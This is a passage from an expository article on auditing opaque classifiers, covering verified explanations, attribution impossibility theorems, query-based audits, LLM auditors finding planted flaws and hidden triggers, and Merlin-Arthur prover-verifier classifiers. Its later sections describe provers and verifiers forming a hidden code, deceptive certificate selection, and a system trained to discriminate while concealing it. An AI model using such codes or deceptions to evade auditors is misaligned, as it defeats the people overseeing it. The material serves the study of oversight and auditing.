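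*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) measures the time needed to explain one image classification on networks of different sizes. A network's activations, the points where its formula can bend, largely determine how hard the proof is.

| Network | Activations | Parameters | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 20 | 31,000 | 21–26 seconds |
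| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 157,000 | 14–48 seconds |
| Three-layer image network | 24,600 | 218,000 | 10–19 minutes |
| Seven-layer image network | 230,000 | 17 million | 74–109 minutes |

The times for the two larger networks are for a weaker kind of explanation, in which the solver has 60 seconds for each question and marks the feature as "unknown" if it runs out of time. The standard kind took four to seven hours per image on the largest network. On that network, the weaker explanations for handwritten digits contained an average of 457 of the 784 pixels, 249 of them unknown. An explanation that lists more than half of the input is of little use to a reader, even with a proof.

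*FAME* is faster because it uses conservative bounds on how far the output could move instead of exact answers. These bounds account for the joint effect of many features, so the method can drop a whole batch at once. On one traffic-sign network, it averaged 7.4 seconds and 322 features per explanation, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for an earlier method. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. The features *FAME* keeps are guaranteed to be sufficient, but some may be unnecessary, because the bounds can be too loose to show that a feature is irrelevant.

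Accepting a small error makes the explanations shorter. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) tested this on networks with two-valued weights, allowing exceptions in up to 1% of cases. When the task was to tell a 0 from an 8, the average explanation shrank from 28.8 pixels to 10.1. Across six such tasks, the computation took roughly 60 to 700 times as long, because the solver had to count exceptions instead of ruling them out.

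Many risk scores are small compared with these image networks, so their size need not prevent a formal explanation. Access to the classifier is the greater obstacle, because the solver needs its formula. An auditor without the formula could compute formal explanations for a surrogate, but Boumazouza and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not carry over to the original. For instance, an auditor could prove that the 23-year-old's non-violent charge forces a low rating under the violent-charge rule, without proving that it does so in the original classifier.

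### Impossibility theorems for attribution

For Shapley values and similar scores, the main theorems are negative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score reveals how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their result applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete: like Shapley values, its scores add up to the gap between this person's output and the average in a comparison population.
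- It is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on the way from a baseline case to the person's.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the person's own, and that some of the comparison population lies outside that range. Its other assumption is that the auditor cannot rule out models that behave one way near the person and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size can represent such functions.

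Under these conditions, no test that uses only the feature's score can distinguish one local behaviour from another better than random guessing. In the terms of the theorem,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst-case figures. If a test detects rising outputs at least 90% of the time in every model that has them, there are models with falling outputs that it recognises no more than 10% of the time.

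The proof is easiest to understand with a single feature. Suppose two risk scores depend only on age, and both give a 30-year-old 0.6 against a population average of 0.4. By completeness, age must have a contribution of +0.2 in both. Yet around the age of 30, one score may rise with age while the other falls. This difference cannot be inferred from the attribution, because the attribution also depends on the scores of people far from 30. Bilodeau and colleagues can adjust those distant scores to combine any local behaviour with any attribution, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

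A positive Shapley value therefore does not show that raising the feature would raise the score, and a value of zero does not show that the feature is irrelevant. This undermines the common use of attributions to advise people on how to get a better decision and to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore. The 23-year-old's Shapley values showed such problems earlier on a small scale, although the theorem does not cover features with only two values.

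A worst-case theorem may matter little if bad cases are rare. To examine how common they are, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a very simple family of one-feature models and proved that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

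The theorems leave several possibilities open. Most attribution methods correctly describe a model known to be linear, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes in the input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also shows that scoring whole groups of features can succeed where scoring single features fails. In the invented classifier, a group score could assign the effect to "under 25 and prior arrest" jointly instead of dividing it between them.

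The auditor can also skip the attribution and test the change directly by querying the classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will detect whether a model responds to a feature, provided its output cannot change faster than a known rate. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries have a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. An auditor who sees only "high" or "low" cannot use this guarantee, because a rating that jumps at a threshold has no maximum rate of change. But for a yes-or-no fact such as the 23-year-old's prior arrest, a single query with the arrest removed shows for certain whether it changes the rating.

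## How much can an auditor learn by asking questions?

An auditor may need many queries to find out whether a feature changes anyone's rating, rather than one particular person's. The number of queries an audit needs is called its query complexity. It depends on the question, what the auditor already knows about the classifier, and what the provider sends back with each rating.

### The guarantee an auditor must meet

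Yadav and colleagues study how many queries an auditor needs in their *XAudit* protocol. The provider answers each query with a label and an explanation until the auditor reaches a verdict of "yes" or "no" about a property of the classifier. The property has a score s between 0 and 1, where 0 means the classifier does not have it at all.

The property must be testable, meaning that two classifiers with the same output on every input must have the same score. Whether a provider has deleted someone's record from its training data is not testable, because two identical classifiers can have different training histories.

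An auditor can test a classifier for feature sensitivity. Two defendants who are alike in everything except age are a responsive pair if the classifier rates them differently. The score s is the share of all pairs differing only in age that are responsive, and the classifier is sensitive to age if there is at least one responsive pair. The same test could show whether pen marks on an X-ray change the output of a model that detects lung cancer.

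The auditor picks two numbers in advance. One is ε, the largest share of responsive pairs that it would be acceptable to miss, and the other is δ, the acceptable risk of missing a larger share. The auditor must then meet two conditions:

- If s is greater than ε, the verdict is "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- If s is 0, the verdict is always "no".

If s lies between 0 and ε, the auditor may give either verdict. Some such gap is unavoidable, because an auditor with a limited number of queries can't be sure of finding one responsive pair among millions.

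### Random pairs

The simplest audit draws pairs at random, queries both members of each, and stops with "yes" at the first responsive pair. It can never give a false "yes". The chance that n pairs all fail to reveal the sensitivity is (1 − s)ⁿ, so the auditor needs about

n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

pairs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 pairs, or 600 queries. The method needs no explanations and works for any type of classifier with any number of features.

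The invented classifier has four pairs of people who differ only in whether they are under 25. Age changes the rating only in the pair with a prior arrest and a non-violent charge, so s is 1/4. Eleven pairs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, have a 95.8% chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) of including that pair. The charge changes the rating in three of its four pairs, so three random pairs have a 98% chance of revealing its effect. Querying all eight combinations once would take fewer queries than testing eleven pairs, but random pairs remain practical when there are too many combinations to try.

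This method's weakness is that it often misses rare effects. If a feature matters in one pair in 1,000, an auditor who tests 300 random pairs has only about a 26% chance of detecting it, and would need about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance.

### Why one counterfactual can be enough

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. It gives one label if the total, w·x + b, is positive and the other if it is negative. A feature affects the output only if its weight is not zero.

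The inputs for which the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two labels. The shortest route from any input x to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and the weights w point in that perpendicular direction. If the provider returns the closest counterfactual x′, then

x − x′ = c·w

for some number c other than zero. The auditor only has to see whether x and x′ differ in age. If they do, the weight on age is not zero, and the classifier is sensitive to it. If they don't, the weight is zero and age never matters. One query therefore settles the question with no risk of error, whatever the value of ε.

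The proof assumes that features can take any numerical value, but the invented classifier's features are all yes-or-no. Its rule can be written in linear form: high if (under 25) + (prior arrest) + 2 × (violent charge) is more than 1.5. If fractional answers were possible, the 23-year-old's closest counterfactual would lower the three values by about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.17, revealing that the weights are in the ratio 1:1:2. With yes-or-no features, a counterfactual has to reverse whole answers, and for five of the eight combinations the closest one never involves age. For a 40-year-old with a violent charge and no prior arrest, it changes only the charge. An auditor who applied the one-query rule to this reply would wrongly conclude that age has no effect.

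The result also depends on how the provider measures distance. Yadav and colleagues use straight-line distance. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual reveals a linear model's boundary under any smooth distance of this kind. If the distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, the closest counterfactual may change just one feature, and their method needs p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features. Wachter and colleagues recommend this summed distance, so the explanations that are easiest to read are less informative for the auditor.

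An auditor interested in only one feature, such as age, does not need all p + 1 queries. A formula in the same paper implies that an input's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of w·x + b divided by a constant. The auditor can request counterfactuals for two inputs that differ only in age and compare how far each input is from its counterfactual. If the two inputs have the same distance and the same label, age has no weight.

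### Anchors and decision trees

Anchors help much less in the worst case. In this version, the auditor keeps track of all the weights that fit the replies so far and chooses each query to rule out as many of them as possible. An anchor can speed this up because it describes a region where the classifier gives every point the same label, so the auditor can use points in that region as extra labelled cases without querying the provider.

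A truthful anchor can be useless. For a linear classifier with no constant term, multiplying every feature of an input by the same positive number never changes its label. An anchor that covers only these multiples therefore gives the auditor no information beyond the label. The auditor then needs on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features, which is the same order as for learning the weights without explanations.

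For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path, the list of tests that led to the decision. If the path includes the feature of interest, the auditor stops and answers "yes". Otherwise, the auditor changes a feature on the path so that the next input follows a different branch, and repeats this until they have seen every path. The number of queries is at most proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

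| Provider's reply | Type of classifier | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, random pairs | any | order (1/ε) log(1/δ) |
| Label and closest counterfactual | linear | 1 |
| Label and anchor | linear | order d log(1/ε) |
| Label and path | decision tree | order of the number of nodes |

The argument for trees wrongly assumes that every feature in a tree affects the output. A tree may split on age and then give the same rating on both branches. Before reporting that the classifier is sensitive to age, an auditor who finds age on a path should therefore look for two cases that differ only in age and receive different ratings from the classifier.

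An auditor can also use counterfactuals to reconstruct a whole tree. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) start with a query in the middle of the range of possible inputs. The counterfactual shows where the nearest change of label is, so they divide the range there and repeat the process in each part until no counterfactual remains. The result matches the original tree or random forest on every input. In tests that included the COMPAS records, this took far fewer queries than an earlier exact method for trees, but in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features the model uses. The provider must also return the closest counterfactual within whatever region the auditor names, and most providers would not offer that.

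### Typical cases

Yadav and colleagues tested their methods on public data about incomes, forest cover and credit defaults. For linear classifiers, they compared worst-case anchors with more typical ones, which covered a box of fixed size around the query. On the income data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries with typical anchors as with worst-case ones to estimate the weights equally well.

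The number of queries for each decision tree was averaged over 1,000 runs of the audit. The feature of interest was sex in the income and credit data, and the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

| Data | Maximum depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
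| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The savings are large, but all of these trees used the feature, so the figures measure only how quickly an auditor can find a sensitivity that exists. To confirm that a tree never tests the feature, the auditor would have to see every path, and the larger trees have hundreds. A provider who anticipates a clean result should therefore expect a longer audit.

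### Auditing as a form of learning

These methods resemble active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program chooses which cases to have labelled. Yadav and colleagues use this resemblance to develop a general auditing method for a finite set of possible classifiers. The auditor starts with the whole set and, after each reply, removes every classifier that conflicts with it. The auditor then chooses the query whose least helpful reply would still rule out the most classifiers. The audit ends when all the remaining classifiers would lead to the same audit verdict.

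Anyone who can learn a classifier exactly in T queries can also audit it in T queries, by learning it and then computing the score. But an audit can often stop sooner. In the invented example, there are 256 ways to assign "high" or "low" to the eight combinations, and an auditor who knows nothing else needs eight queries to identify the right one. Two queries can be enough to show that age matters, if they happen to form the responsive pair, but showing that a feature never matters would take all eight.

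*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) applies similar ideas to demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. It adds a requirement called manipulation-proofness, which means that every classifier that fits the auditor's recorded answers must have nearly the same gap between groups. Otherwise the provider could pass the audit and then switch to a less fair classifier that still gives the recorded answers.

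*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses surrogates to audit language models. Among the surrogates that fit the model's answers so far, it looks for those with the largest and smallest gaps between groups, then chooses queries to narrow the range between those two gaps.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to learn only how a classifier's outputs compare between members of different groups, so that the audit doesn't reveal the whole classifier. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Both bounds depend on how easily one such comparison could change, within the given type of model, while the others stay the same. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate the gaps between groups accurately while several different classifiers were still consistent with the answers.

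### When the assumptions fail

The one-query result holds only if the auditor knows that the classifier is linear, which outsiders seldom know about a secret risk score. Suppose a score uses age only for people with prior arrests. If the auditor asks about someone with no arrests, the closest counterfactual may leave age unchanged, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the score ignores age. Random pairs avoid this risk because they need no assumption about the type of model. Even after a reassuring counterfactual, an auditor should still use some queries on random pairs.

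A dishonest provider could answer every query using a model other than the one it deploys. No choice of queries can expose this, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold the deployed model and answer the auditor's queries instead.

### A language model as the auditor

Feature sensitivity concerns one feature that the auditor has already chosen. An auditor who does not know where the fault lies has to search for it. In the stroke study mentioned earlier, Liu and Yang tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do this using only queries.

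They had trained eight models, four types for each of two outcomes: death, and death or dependency. From each they made three flawed copies, giving 32 models in all. Every flaw changed the model's log-odds, the scale on which these models add up risk. The flaws were of three kinds:

- Underestimated groups: the model's log-odds were 1 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women with a loss of half the visual field. A change of this size turns a 50% risk into 27%.
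- Reversed risk factors: in one model, for example, older patients appeared less likely to die than younger ones.
- Implausible steps: in another, the log-odds jumped by 1 at the age of 69.

The AI audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could write code to obtain predictions but could not see the model or any patient records. The instructions were the same for clean and flawed models of a given type. They listed the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the reports in advance, and a program applied them. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. Each call could return predictions for many inputs, so the study shows what query access can reveal but not how few queries are enough.

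The AI found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the AI listed the planted flaw first.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws caught all 24. They wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw they had planted, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas the AI had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. The AI was given a list of problem types, so the study does not show how well the AI would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

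### False alarms

The AI also reported many other problems, 1,132 in total. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports against the audited models. To pass, a reported group effect or step had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a supposedly reversed factor had to lower the predicted risk on average. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then examined the failures more closely:

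| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described real but small effects. Nearly all the effects below the threshold were steps in tree-based models, whose outputs consist of steps by design, and the typical size was only 0.15. The AI listed about 20 problems per audit for tree-based models, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions.

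The results for clean models are more worrying. The AI reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits, and the first problem on the list passed the check in only six. A regulator who took the first problem as proof of a fault would often judge a clean model faulty. A program could test each reported problem with further queries and filter out many of the false alarms before anyone reads the list.

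### Surrogate error

The AI's surrogates matched the audited models more closely than those of a human analyst, who had fitted an additive model with two interactions. The average error in log-odds was 0.126 for the AI and 0.186 for the analyst, or about 3 and 5 percentage points for a patient with a risk near 50%. The AI's surrogate had the smaller error for 29 of the 32 models. Both did worst on the neural networks, where the AI's error was 0.269 and the analyst's was 0.302.

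The AI achieved this with much longer formulas. Its surrogates typically had 128 terms, including about 25 products of two features, while the analyst's had 42 terms. A program can use a formula that long to predict the classifier's output, but a judge or defendant could not read it. Liu and Yang did not test how accurate the AI's surrogates would be if limited to 42 terms, so the comparison does not show that the AI is better at writing surrogates people can read.

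### Other tests of AI auditors

An earlier experiment with simulated patients produced fewer false alarms. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small neural network on records that hid many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six audits, three of them with query access only. On a network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm in six audits, and none in the three with query access only. The false-alarm rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the threshold was twice as high as in the stroke study and the networks were smoother than tree-based models.

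Less capable models did worse on the same task. Two found the group but set the age limit at 70, and a third did not find the group. A simple script that tried every combination of up to three conditions, with an optional age limit, also set the limit at 70, in less than a second.

The number of queries matters more when a flaw affects very few cases. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs review by a physicist. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written rules and up to 150 test requests per network. The model found all five flaws that disabled a rule or shifted a threshold, but only one of three hidden triggers. These triggers made a network wrongly approve certain requests when the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

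Such requests make up at most 0.25% of those drawn evenly from the allowed ranges, so an auditor would need about 1,200 random requests to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one. Nusrat and Nusrat also compared the networks directly with the rules on about 400,000 requests, which separated every flawed network from the healthy ones in under a second. They could do this because the rules gave the correct answer to every request. An auditor of a risk score usually has no such rules.

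## Can a classifier be made to prove its reasons?

Surrogates and query audits leave the classifier unchanged, and the auditor has to infer the reasons for its decisions. Researchers have also designed classifiers that must provide evidence for each decision, and a separate program checks that evidence. The idea comes from the study of interactive proofs in theoretical computer science.

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) gives the two conditions for such a system. The system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can when the right answer is "no". Completeness here is unrelated to the completeness of Shapley values. In the paper's example, two programs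 learned to determine whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier checks that spot. If there is no plus, the prover sends the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

Interactive proofs usually allow a small chance of accepting a false claim. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), many researchers consider this allowance critical to the power of such proofs. Without it, interactive proofs can establish only claims in NP, which have a written proof that a computer can check quickly.

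### Two provers and a verifier

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, turned this idea into a classifier made of three programs:

- Merlin sees the whole case and selects a few features that support the right class.
- Morgana also sees the whole case, but selects features that will make Arthur name the wrong class.
- Arthur sees only the selected features, without knowing who selected them, and either names a class or answers "Don't know!".

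Neither prover can invent a feature, so everything Arthur sees is true of the case. The features Merlin selects serve as the explanation of the decision.

Earlier systems of this type had no Morgana, so the other two programs could develop a code. Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island, and Arthur would get every picture right. All the information about the class would come from Merlin's choice of feature, so the features themselves would not explain the classification.

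Morgana makes this code unsafe by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur can't tell which prover sent it, so the best response to sea or sky becomes "Don't know!". Merlin then has to show part of the boat or the island. In training, Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) × (loss on Merlin's features) + γ × (loss on Morgana's features)

where γ sets the importance of resisting Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues kept it above 0.5.

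They also saw such a code develop when they trained Merlin and Arthur without Morgana on images of the digits 1 to 5. Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin's features carried little information about the digit. When they included Morgana, the code disappeared, and Arthur made more errors when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

The number of features Merlin may show matters for the invented classifier too. Suppose its ratings are the right answers and Merlin may show one fact. A violent charge proves a high rating, but no single fact proves a low one. If Arthur answers "low" to a non-violent charge, Morgana can show him the same fact about the 23-year-old and get a wrong answer. If he answers "Don't know!" instead, Merlin can never establish a low rating. If Merlin may show two facts, "under 25" and "prior arrest" together prove the 23-year-old's high rating, and a non-violent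 charge together with either "25 or older" or "no prior arrest" proves every low one.

### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can estimate the system's two error rates from test cases. The completeness error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features. The soundness error, ε_s, is how often Morgana's features make Arthur name the wrong class; "Don't know!" does not count as an error here. Each rate is taken from the class where it is highest.

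What the auditor really wants to know is whether Merlin's features are good evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this by average precision. Pick a case y at random, let Merlin select its features M(y), and find the share of all cases with those features that belong to the same class as y. Averaged over y, this is

Pr(M) = E_y [ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | x has the features M(y) ) ]

where c is the true class. An anchor's precision has nearly the same definition but concerns the classifier's decision. Here, high precision means that the features are informative about the right answer, whatever any model says.

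An auditor can seldom measure average precision directly, because a set of features detailed enough to determine the class may occur only once in the data. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on average precision from the two error rates.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues use 14 imaginary images to show that low error rates alone do not guarantee high precision. In class A, six images each show a different fish, and one image shows six different fruits. In class B, six images each show one of those fruits, and one image shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever possible, and Arthur answers accordingly.

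This fails only for the two crowded images, so both error rates are 1/7. But each individual fish appears in one image of each class, so seeing it reveals nothing about the class. The average precision is therefore 0.5.

The trick works because the fish are spread out in class A and concentrated in a single image in class B. Morgana can exploit them only in that one image. Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures this imbalance. For a feature z from a set F, it uses the ratio

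P(z | a case in the other class has some feature in F) / P(z | a case in this class has some feature in F)

Any class B image with a fish contains all the fish, so the numerator is 1. A class A image with a fish contains a given fish with probability 1/6, so the ratio is 6. For each class and each set of features F, the ratio is averaged over the cases in that class that have a feature from F, using the worst feature in each case. κ is the largest of these averages. In this example κ is 6, and with more fish and fruit it could be arbitrarily large.

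### The bound

The bound must also allow for a weak Morgana, who may miss misleading features that exist. The relative success rate, α, compares the two provers on cases that contain a feature Merlin could use to convince Arthur of a given class. It is Morgana's success rate when that class is wrong, divided by Merlin's when it is right, for whichever class gives the lower figure. With B as the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

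Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

The table gives the guaranteed precision for classes of equal size, a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 2%.

| κ | Equally strong provers (α = 1) | Morgana half as successful (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

With κ at 40, the guarantee is worthless, because uninformative features already have a precision of 0.5. The formula depends on κ, ε_s and α only through κε_s/α, so a soundness error ten times smaller offsets a κ ten times larger. For the fish and fruit, the formula gives 0.36, a correct lower bound but well below the true precision of 0.5.

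Explanations of individual decisions can be poor even when their average precision is high. An average of 0.93 guarantees only that about 65% of people get an explanation with a precision of at least 0.8.

Sampling error weakens the guarantee further. With 4,600 test cases from each class, an auditor who wants 95% confidence has to add 2.2 percentage points to both error rates. For equally strong provers, this lowers the figures in the first two rows from 0.93 to 0.88 and from 0.78 to 0.62. If the test cases do not represent the population, the auditor must allow for that as well.

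A second theorem avoids κ, but it requires a Morgana that finds every misleading feature. If Arthur then fails on a share ε of cases, the remaining cases include a group, at least 1 − ε of the total, in which Merlin's features fully determine the class. In the example, this group is the 12 images with a single fish or fruit. Searching for every misleading feature is feasible for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven features out of 14, but there are about 100 billion ways to choose seven out of 130.

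### The two unknowns

An auditor can measure the error rates but generally cannot measure κ or α. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of different selections Merlin could make from one case. If Merlin may show one fact out of 12, κ is at most 12, and the error rates in the table guarantee a precision of 0.75. If Merlin may show two, there are 66 possible pairs and the guarantee drops to 0.37. The 23-year-old's rating takes two facts to explain, so only the lower guarantee applies to it.

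The danger with α is that Merlin's task may be much easier than Morgana's. In one constructed example, images in the first class have only a few bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. Each has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin only has to show the few bright pixels, and Arthur checks their total. To mislead Arthur about an image in the second class, Morgana has to find a few pixels with the right total among the many in the image, which is NP-hard. The system would appear sound even though Merlin's features for the first class were uninformative.

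Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data. They suggest giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's, for example by allowing more attempts.

### How hard is it to exploit κ?

A dishonest provider could try to design Merlin and Arthur together so that they pass the tests while exchanging uninformative features. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies how difficult this is. A certificate is whatever Merlin shows Arthur, and the provider wants the lowest possible precision without exceeding the permitted error rates.

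Wäldchen proves that finding the best deception is NP-hard. The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. Each point becomes a person outside the class, and each link becomes two people inside the class and two certificates. One certificate is true only of those two people, so it is honest evidence. The other is also true of the two outsiders at the ends of the link, so it has a precision of 0.5.

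The provider wants to use as many of the uninformative certificates as possible, but under the soundness limit these certificates can cover only k outsiders. Choosing the best k outsiders is the same as finding the k points with the most links among them.

Approximating the best deception is also hard. If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture about finding dense parts of networks holds, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best deception, where m is the number of possible certificates. This factor grows slowly with m and, ignoring constants, is about 10 for 100 million certificates, whereas the gap between the observed error and the worst possible deception can be of order m.

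The theorem also concerns the worst case, so deception may be easy on a particular data set. Wäldchen acknowledges this, noting that classification itself is NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning often succeeds at it. The paper still concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative", which is more than a worst-case result can support. Hardness offers little protection when there are few certificates to search, although κ is then small as well. The provider faces a further obstacle because a deceptive strategy must carry over from the training data to the test data.

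### Hiding discrimination in census data

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a provider could use such a system to discriminate in secret. They trained it on US census records to accept men and reject women, as a biased employer might, and let Merlin show Arthur one feature. They also penalised Merlin for showing the sex feature, to encourage concealment. At first they removed marital status and relationship (which includes values such as "husband"), because these reveal a person's sex.

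| Requirement | Penalty for showing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No soundness | moderate | Discriminates and hides it |
| Soundness of at least 90% | moderate | Discriminates but shows sex |
| Soundness of at least 90% | high | Hides sex, but accuracy falls to 45% |

Without the soundness requirement, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex. Once Arthur had to resist Morgana, this code stopped working, and the system could not both discriminate and hide it. Ordinary networks trained to do both succeeded, identifying a person's sex with over 98% accuracy while six standard explanation methods gave that feature little weight.

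The result changed when the researchers put the marital status and relationship features back. The system then discriminated with 71% accuracy without showing sex, mostly by using relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. An auditor would see relationship in the explanations but would still have to recognise it as a stand-in for sex. The same would be true of a risk score that used a defendant's neighbourhood in place of race.

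### Testing the bound on digits

To compare the bound with the true precision, Wäldchen and colleagues needed data in which the same features recur. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained the system to tell 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. One set of pixels that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

The measured precision was always above the bound. The two were close when Merlin could show many pixels, but the bound fell sharply when he could show very few. Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits, which raised the completeness error for that digit. The bound was also too low when Morgana used a stronger search method than Merlin.

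Because the researchers could not measure κ and α, they assumed that neither was extreme. The results support that assumption for two pairs of digits but give little indication of how large κ would be in criminal records.

### Replacing the classifier

A Merlin-Arthur system is a new classifier that replaces an opaque one, so it cannot show why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score. An auditor cannot build one around COMPAS from outside, because the provider would have to train and deploy it. Merlin and Arthur may themselves be opaque neural networks, so the guarantee covers the evidence behind a decision but not how Arthur gets from that evidence to the answer.

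Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the law could require commercial classifiers, for example in hiring, to have high completeness and soundness. The auditor would treat the system's past decisions as correct, which makes the completeness error zero, and would measure soundness with their own Morgana. With a soundness error of 2%, balanced classes and equally strong provers, the guaranteed precision would be 0.98 for κ = 1 and 0.83 for κ = 10. The auditor could then inspect Merlin's features for race, sex or close substitutes.

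This proposal measures precision against the system's decisions, not real outcomes, so a system could pass while predicting badly. But measuring it against real outcomes means the guaranteed precision cannot exceed the completeness, so if Arthur correctly predicts reoffending for 70% of people, the guarantee is at most 0.70.

The theory also assumes that a person's features fully determine the class. This is false for reoffending, because two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release. Merlin also receives the right class during training, but nobody knows it when a judge has to decide about bail, so Merlin would then have to select evidence without it.

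### Other prover-verifier games

According to Wäldchen and colleagues, Chang and colleagues had already used the three-player design in 2019, adding an adversarial prover and showing that the provers' best strategy is to select informative features. Their proof assumes that features are independent and does not quantify what happens when the programs play imperfectly. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* uses a single prover and studies when training leads to perfect completeness and soundness. This may be impossible if the prover can show only a few features, as when it can show only one fact about the 23-year-old.

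Debate, a proposal from 2018, shows the verifier the evidence from both sides at once. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a data set in which seeing both sides' evidence lets the verifier classify every case correctly, even though each feature is uninformative on its own. The two features together identify the case, so a bound like theirs holds only if the verifier judges each prover's evidence separately.

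### From pixels to concepts

The Merlin-Arthur classifier works poorly on large photographs, and people find scattered pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) first converts each image into a list of concepts, such as objects or words that might appear in a caption. Merlin and Morgana then select concepts from this list to show Arthur, who sees 32 of them for a photograph. When the system is in use, Merlin works from the concepts alone.

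The table compares this system with the pixel version and with an ordinary neural network. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 kinds of things, and ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000. The classes in COCOLogic follow logical rules about the objects in a photograph.

| Data | Network accuracy | Pixel version: completeness | Pixel version: soundness | Concept version: completeness | Concept version: soundness |
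|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

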